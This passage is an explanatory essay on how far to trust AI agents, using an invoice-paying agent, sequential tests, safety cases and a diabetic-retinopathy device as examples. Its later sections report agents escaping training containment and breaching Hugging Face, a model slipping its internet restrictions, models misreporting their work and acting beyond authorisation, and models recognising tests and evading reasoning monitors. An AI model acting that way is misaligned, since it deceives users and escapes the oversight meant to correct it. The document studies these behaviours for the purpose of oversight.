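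Interruptions may increase with experience even if users are catching a smaller share of the agent's mistakes. The increase is often taken as a sign of learning, because a user who approves each action in advance has little need to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run can watch and step in when something goes wrong. But suppose the agent goes wrong in 6% of a new user's turns and 30% of an experienced user's, because the experienced user gives it harder tasks. Interrupting 5% of turns could catch up to 83% of the new user's errors, while interrupting 9% could catch at most 30% of the experienced user's.

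The increase in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it sooner.

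Some users may approve each action by hand without checking it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. A user who clicks "yes" without reading already relies on the agent, so switching to automatic approval changes little.

Figures from Anthropic's staff are just as ambiguous. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that success on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. A rise in success from 40% to 80% would have cut failures by two-thirds, making it reasonable to intervene less. A rise from 20% to 40% would have cut failures by only a quarter, in which case the staff may have reduced their interventions too much.

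To tell learning from complacency, researchers would need to determine which of the agent's actions were wrong, and this would be the difficult part. They could then follow the same users over time and measure the share of right actions they let through and the share of wrong ones they stopped. They could also check whether automatic approval increases mainly on the kinds of task the agent does well. A user who has learned should become more cautious after a bad model update, while a complacent one would carry on as before. Anthropic probably has enough data to study this, since one of its later reports covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people.

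One form of complacency, assuming that an agent will ask for help when it needs it, would be especially hard to see in such data. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists this assumption among twelve ways in which engineers may rely too much on software-testing agents, but gives no figures on how often it occurs. A user who waits for the agent to ask won't notice the mistakes it makes confidently.

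### The reviewer as a component

A human reviewer is part of the system, and his failure rate can be far higher than the 20% assumed for the clerk. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%. This is the opposite of what one would expect, so a manager can't simply choose the most suspicious person as a reviewer.

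If the clerk caught 53.4% of wrong payments, using the agent with checks would be worthwhile only if its success rate were above about 98.4%, compared with 96.4% if he caught 80%. For the company, a clerk must catch at least about 25% of wrong payments to be worth $5 a check. Below that catch rate, any agent unreliable enough to need checking is too unreliable to use even with it. A clerk who caught 18.7% would therefore not be worth paying for, whatever the agent's success rate.

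People are likely to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1996 study that traced excessive trust partly to machines performing consistently well at tasks their operators didn't fully understand. If an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and a clerk reviews 50 a day, he will see an error about once a month, and nearly all of his experience suggests that checking is pointless.

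A decline in the clerk's attention can cancel out improvements in the agent. Suppose the agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the share of failures the clerk catches falls from 80% to 50%. The share of payments that go wrong then rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. These catch rates are invented, and how fast a real clerk's attention declines will depend on the clerk and the work.

The company wouldn't notice the decline from the clerk's reports, because he reports few errors both when there are few and when he misses them. His record would also be weaker evidence about the agent. If he catches 80% of errors, about 1,200 checked payments in which he finds nothing wrong are enough to justify dropping the checks, but if he catches only 20%, the company would need nearly 4,800.

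### Improving the catch rate

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

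These findings can all be true. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and explanations raise the share of its answers that people accept from 70% to 90%, regardless of whether they are right. Out of 100 answers, people now accept 81 right ones instead of 63, and nine wrong ones instead of seven. They will usually do better than they would alone, but they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Explanations seem to help more when they give the reader something to check. In another study that Lumbroso cites, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they had a source to consult or could notice an inconsistency. For an invoice, a link to the signed delivery note would be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the payment is correct.

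Displaying a system's confidence can help only if the confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones well and people act on it. If a program applied the confidence thresholds, the clerk would not have to interpret a percentage for every payment.

The company could also make the clerk decide before he sees the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. This also exposes omissions, because the clerk does the work again. But suppose the agent is right 99% of the time and the clerk 95%, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 6% of invoices, and the agent will be right in 84% of those cases. Always using the clerk's answer would therefore make the results worse, so disagreements should be checked again. Having the clerk decide first costs about as much as handling the invoices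 by hand, so it makes most sense for large payments or a small sample.

Seeded errors give the clerk the practice he lacks. The company adds made-up wrong payments to his queue, records whether he stops them, and, if he approves one, cancels it before money leaves the bank. If he catches all of the first 14, the company can be 95% confident that his catch rate is above 80%. Seeding also makes errors more common, which gives him more reason to pay attention. But it measures only how well he catches the kinds of error the company thought to invent, and he may learn to recognise the seeded ones, just as a model may recognise a test. For example, if every seeded fraud uses the same fake bank, he can catch them all by looking for that bank and still miss a real fraud.

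### Whether trust is the right question

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making the match between trust and reliability the main goal. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips and injures her head. The tool deserved her trust, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

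Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which even the goals may be unclear. To say whether someone trusts an AI system to the right degree, researchers need to know which of its answers are correct, and large-world problems often have no correct answers. An AI may also change what its user wants, and therefore the standard for judging the AI. Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI systems work out the goals and options together, as part of what they call bidirectional alignment.

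The argument is persuasive in the case of a person who asks an AI whether to change careers, because the share of its advice she accepts is a poor measure of how good her decision is. It is less persuasive in the hiker's case. The tool could measure distance, but she relied on it to choose a safe route, so her trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity.

Benk and Sokol consider the objection that researchers only need a more exact definition of good reliance, based on stated costs and probabilities. They answer that such a definition works only when someone has already settled what the decision is about. That is true, but a company has to settle this anyway before it lets an agent act unchecked, because nobody will reconsider the goal with each payment. If the invoice company can't say what counts as a correct payment in a contract dispute, it should leave those disputes to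 a person. It can still compare its reliance with the agent's record on invoices where it knows what a correct payment is.

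## Extending and withdrawing autonomy task by task

The invoice company can give its agent a little freedom to pay one kind of invoice without checks, extend that freedom as evidence builds up, and withdraw it if the evidence turns bad. The kind should be narrow enough for a single failure rate to describe the agent's performance on it, such as undisputed invoices from domestic suppliers. The agent can then pay those on its own while the clerk still handles every dispute.

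### From shadowing the clerk to paying alone

| Stage | What happens | What moves the agent up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | The clerk pays, and the agent records what it would have done | 83 invoices in a row without a mistake | A failure rate clearly above 3.6% ends the trial |
| Every payment checked | The agent prepares each payment, and the clerk approves or stops it | A pass in the sequential test described below | Three mistakes close together, or one grave mistake of a kind nobody expected |
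| Random sample checked | The agent pays, and the clerk audits one payment in five afterwards | 958 audited payments without a mistake | The same, or a justified complaint from a supplier |
| Reliance with monitoring | The agent pays, the clerk audits one payment in 20, and a program compares payments with bank statements | Nothing further | The same, or a new model, or a change in the invoices |

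While the agent and the clerk work side by side, the agent can't cause wrong payments, but it also sends no emails, so the company can't see how it handles suppliers' replies. The company sees this once the agent prepares real payments for the clerk to approve. When payments later go out without that approval, auditing a sample shows how the agent performs on its own and can reveal mistakes that the clerk had been approving.

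The company should require more evidence to extend the agent's autonomy than to withdraw it. If the agent gets 99.9% of payments right, keeping an unnecessary clerk costs about $3.40 per invoice. If its accuracy has fallen unnoticed to 95%, going without the clerk costs $75 per invoice. A well-founded suspicion that accuracy has fallen is therefore enough reason to bring back the clerk's checks while someone investigates.

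How much autonomy to withdraw after a failure depends on the cause. If the agent misreads one supplier's new invoice layout, a clerk can take over that supplier's invoices and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent has falsified an entry in its log, the company should resume checking all its work, because its track record on every task may depend on that log.

### A test that can stop early

The director could decide when to end full checks by using the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It allows a decision after each invoice is checked, so she can stop early if the agent is plainly good or plainly bad. With a fixed test, she would have to check a set number of invoices before deciding.

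She chooses a failure rate she would accept, 0.3%, and one she wants to rule out, 1%. After each invoice she updates a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a 1% failure rate divided by their probability at 0.3%. The ratio starts at 1. A correct payment multiplies it by 0.99/0.997, or about 0.993, and a wrong one by 0.01/0.003, or about 3.3.

Suppose she will tolerate a 5% risk of rejecting an agent that fails 0.3% of the time and a 5% risk of accepting one that fails 1% of the time. She then accepts the lower rate when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or one in 19, and rejects the agent when it reaches 19. If the agent makes no mistakes, she can stop when

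(0.99 / 0.997)^n ≤ 1 / 19,

which takes 418 invoices. Each failure cancels about 171 correct payments.

| Failures so far | Accept the lower rate at invoice | Reject if the latest failure came by invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | Not possible |
| 1 | 590 | Not possible |
| 2 | 762 | Not possible |
| 3 | 934 | 97 |
| 4 | 1,106 | 269 |

Two failures can't end the trial, even if they occur on the first two invoices, but a third failure within the first 97 invoices does. The trial takes about 800 invoices on average for an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%. A fixed-length test with the same risks would take about 1,300 invoices and allow up to seven failures.

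These figures assume that somebody notices every mistake. If mistakes are noticed only when the clerk checks, and he catches 80% of them, the agent needs about 523 payments with no mistake found instead of 418.

### What a pass leaves open

The test only compares two failure rates, so a pass doesn't prove that the agent's rate is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, 418 clean invoices rule out only rates above about 0.71%. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, too often for unchecked use, would still pass about 70% of the time. Relying on it would earn the company $3 less per invoice than keeping the clerk. The test mainly protects the company against the more expensive mistake of relying on an agent that fails 1% of the time, which would earn $11 less. A pass therefore moves the agent only to sample audits, where the company can collect the 958 clean payments it needs before relying on the agent fully.

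A pass also applies only to invoices like those in the test, and the test gives equal weight to a $50 mistake and a $50,000 one. A pass is even weaker evidence if the company repeats the test until the agent passes. Suppose an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions after each failed test, but the changes don't improve the agent. An agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The company should count failed tests and ask for more evidence after each one.

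### Noticing a decline

The director could use the same arithmetic to monitor an agent that already makes payments on its own. She adds 171 points for each failure that an audit finds, subtracts one for each correct payment, and brings back full checks if the total reaches 418. The total must never fall below zero. Otherwise, 5,000 correct payments could offset 29 later failures, and a newly broken agent could do a great deal of damage before anyone acted. E. S. Page, a British statistician, published this kind of running total in 1954 for detecting faults in factory production.

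Even so, audits reveal problems slowly. If the agent's failure rate jumped to 1% and the clerk audited one payment in 20, he would need to audit 300 payments on average to see three failures. By then the agent would have made about 6,000 payments, 60 of them wrong, at a cost of $120,000. Supplier complaints and bank reconciliations may reveal the problem sooner, and the bank's daily limit caps the loss in the meantime.

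### When the model changes

All of this evidence concerns one version of the agent. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), found that several researchers want systems that learn and adapt to be verified continually rather than certified once. They also note that methods for doing this are still incomplete. A rented language model needs continual verification too, because its supplier can replace the model.

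Some of the old evidence still applies when the company replaces the agent. The bank still enforces its payment limit, and the company still knows what share of its invoices are disputed. It can also test the new agent on past invoices whose right answers it has already established. The clerk's catch rate is less certain to stay the same, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to see.

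The old agent's record can also help directly if the two agents behave alike. The new agent fails either where the old one failed or where the old one succeeded, so its failure rate satisfies

q_new ≤ q_old + d,

where *d* is the chance that the new agent gets an invoice wrong that the old one got right. Suppose audits of 10,000 payments by the old agent found 15 mistakes. At 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about 0.23%. To keep the new agent below 0.31%, the company has to show that *d* is below 0.08%, which takes about 3,750 past invoices on which the new agent never goes wrong where the old one was right.

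A program can compare the two agents' decisions, so the clerk has to judge only the invoices on which they differ, rather than look up 3,750 right answers. The combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of its two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time. If the new agent behaves very differently from the old one, the clerk will have to judge so many invoices that he is in effect testing the new agent from scratch.

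A new model should therefore go back at least to the stage where the clerk checks every payment, though replays may shorten that stage. The company can keep the old version running until the new one has passed, if its contract entitles it to notice of updates. A change that can't affect the agent's decisions, such as a new colour scheme for the clerk's screen, doesn't require any of this.

### An approved system for eye disease

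People act on the conclusions of one medical device without checking each one. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called *diabetic retinopathy*, which can cause blindness if untreated. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many people with diabetes don't get them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, the first device it authorised to screen for the condition without a clinician interpreting the images.

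The system's task is very narrow. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that she doesn't and should return for screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial behind the approval. The researchers froze the software before the trial began and enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes. A specialist reading centre judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images. The analysis covered 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

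| Measure | Threshold set beforehand | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it detects) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it clears) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software also produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes the reading centre could judge. Its sensitivity passed narrowly, since five more missed patients would have put it below 85%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't rule out a sensitivity below 85%.

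A system that misses about one diseased patient in eight would be unacceptable in many jobs. Weighing losses against benefits, as the invoice company did, shows why it can be acceptable here. Retinopathy usually develops slowly and the patient is due to return within a year, so a miss causes a smaller loss than it would for a fast-growing cancer. The benefit of an extra examination is large because the alternative is often no examination at all.

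The share of cleared patients who actually have the disease depends on how common it is. In the trial, where about a quarter of the patients had it, about 4% of negative results were wrong. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5% have it, only about 0.7% of negative results would be wrong, but two out of three referrals would be unnecessary.

The FDA's announcement, *FDA permits marketing of artificial intelligence-based device to detect certain diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), limits the system to one model of camera and to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes some groups, including pregnant patients and people with persistent vision loss. For this type of device, the FDA also requires operator training and a protocol describing what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.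 The approval therefore covers a specific task, group of patients and version of the system, while few claims about language-model agents are limited in this way.

Results since then have been mixed on accuracy and good on access. Verbraak and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in a Primary Care Setting*, tested a European version on Dutch patients. It detected 79.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, which is below the American threshold, but the confidence interval (66.5% to 87.9%) is too wide to show a real decline. It detected every sight-threatening case. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned patients aged 8 to 21 to the system or to an ordinary referral. All patients in the AI group completed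 an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

### Arguments that join the evidence together

A trial of 819 patients can cover most of the situations the eye system will encounter, but an agent that writes emails and operates other programs faces far more kinds of situation. IDA, the American defence research institute that published Tate's paper, holds that ordinary testing cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face. People who rely on such a system therefore need an argument that connects its tests with other evidence.

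Engineers call a written argument of this kind a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

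Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. The main claim is usually too vague for any evidence to support it directly, so the authors break it down into claims that evidence can support. The invoice company could build its case like this:

1. The main claim is that the agent can safely pay undisputed domestic invoices unchecked.
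2. The director makes this precise. Fewer than 0.31% of payments will be wrong, and no day's losses will exceed $20,000.
3. She matches each part with evidence. Tests and audits support the failure rate, and the limit at the bank supports the cap on losses. The running total of audit results supports a further claim, that the company will notice if the agent gets worse.
4. She defends the steps between the evidence and the claims. For example, she has to explain why last quarter's invoices are a good guide to next quarter's.

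The method also requires her to write down reasons for doubt, which Bloomfield and colleagues call *defeaters*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as an audit that finds 12 wrong payments in 1,000. An *undercutting* defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the scoring script compared the wrong columns, since the agent might still be excellent. She then has to answer each defeater or weaken her claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the remaining doubts is still a research topic, so in practice she usually has to judge whether those doubts matter.

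### How a safety case can fail

A safety case can be long and orderly but still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and had left open about 40% of the hazards it listed. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

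People who write a safety case usually want its conclusion to be true. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt, along with missing hazards and inadequate tests, and suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. At the invoice company, somebody who gains nothing from giving the agent more autonomy should write that counter-case.

Another weakness of arguments about language models is that evidence that looks separate may depend on one assumption. Suppose a developer argues that its model behaves well in tests and that monitors would catch any misbehaviour in use. Both parts of the argument fail together if the model can recognise tests and hide its intentions from monitors. This is similar to common-cause failure in redundant systems.

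### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most safety cases concern a finished system, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

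The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if that rate passes a set limit. They would also store transcripts where nobody can alter them. Automated graders would not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers.

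IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one could veto the training run. Those in charge of training would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Individual vetoes are a sensible protection against the bias that ruined the Nimrod safety case, though every reviewer would still work for the company that wants the model.

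OpenAI had already used part of this approach in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after the September pause, and now requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes stages much like the invoice company's. A model starts in sealed research environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then it reaches the public, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring at the start, and more on the model's own alignment as its access widens.

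The evidence for the monitoring is encouraging but limited. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. In the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had built the monitors with this incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would perform in a new one.

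An incident on 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. A model in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence of how quickly people act on an alert, as well as how quickly they receive it.

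### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. The model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, meant for longer tasks with less human help. The decision, announced on 28 September, was separate from the pause in training, and the incident of 20 September involved a different model.

GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

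The model had improved in another way, giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within what the user had authorised. The invoice company could face the same trade-off, because an agent that never gives up on an invoice will complete more payments, including some it should have passed to the clerk.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, because the company gave up a planned product after poor results. It is weaker evidence of how strict the standard is, because the reports don't include failure rates or a pass mark, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base model, and those will need the same tests.

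OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's own report that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem similar to the dishonesty that had stopped its predecessor. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi suspects that equal scores from such a model conceal a decline in alignment, but the scores alone can't show whether this is true.

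Comparing each model with the previous one can also hide a large rise in the failure rate, because each increase looks small. If a developer accepted a rate 10% higher with each release, it would be 61% higher after five releases. A fixed threshold, like the one for the eye system, prevents this.

### Who checks the developer

OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A company that relies on OpenAI's models can't repeat most of those tests, so it matters whether anyone else outside OpenAI can.

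On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The framework includes a state register of AI auditors, which helps outsiders find out who does the checking but doesn't by itself oblige developers to hire an auditor. On the day of the signing, OpenAI called on Congress to make testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports compulsory for the most advanced systems nationwide.

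The federal government chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in which each company promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An outside auditor may find problems that employees overlook or don't want to report, but a company faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

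OpenAI presented its next step as keeping that promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each one needs, they get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and staff. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

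- training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case needs claims like these, and OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra cast doubt on the fourth. An assessor with access to the training data can look for undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim) that no customer could find, such as a reward that encouraged a model to hide its mistakes.

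The agreements still leave OpenAI with considerable control. thezvi objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say where a refusal has limited its conclusions, so readers can at least see which parts of the argument rest on evidence that nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

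Several developers also want common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Customers would find it easier to compare developers if they all used the same tests instead of choosing their own. But if the developers alone wrote the standards, passing would mean only that a model met a level they had agreed to accept. The invoice company would still have to check whether that level was high enough for its payments.
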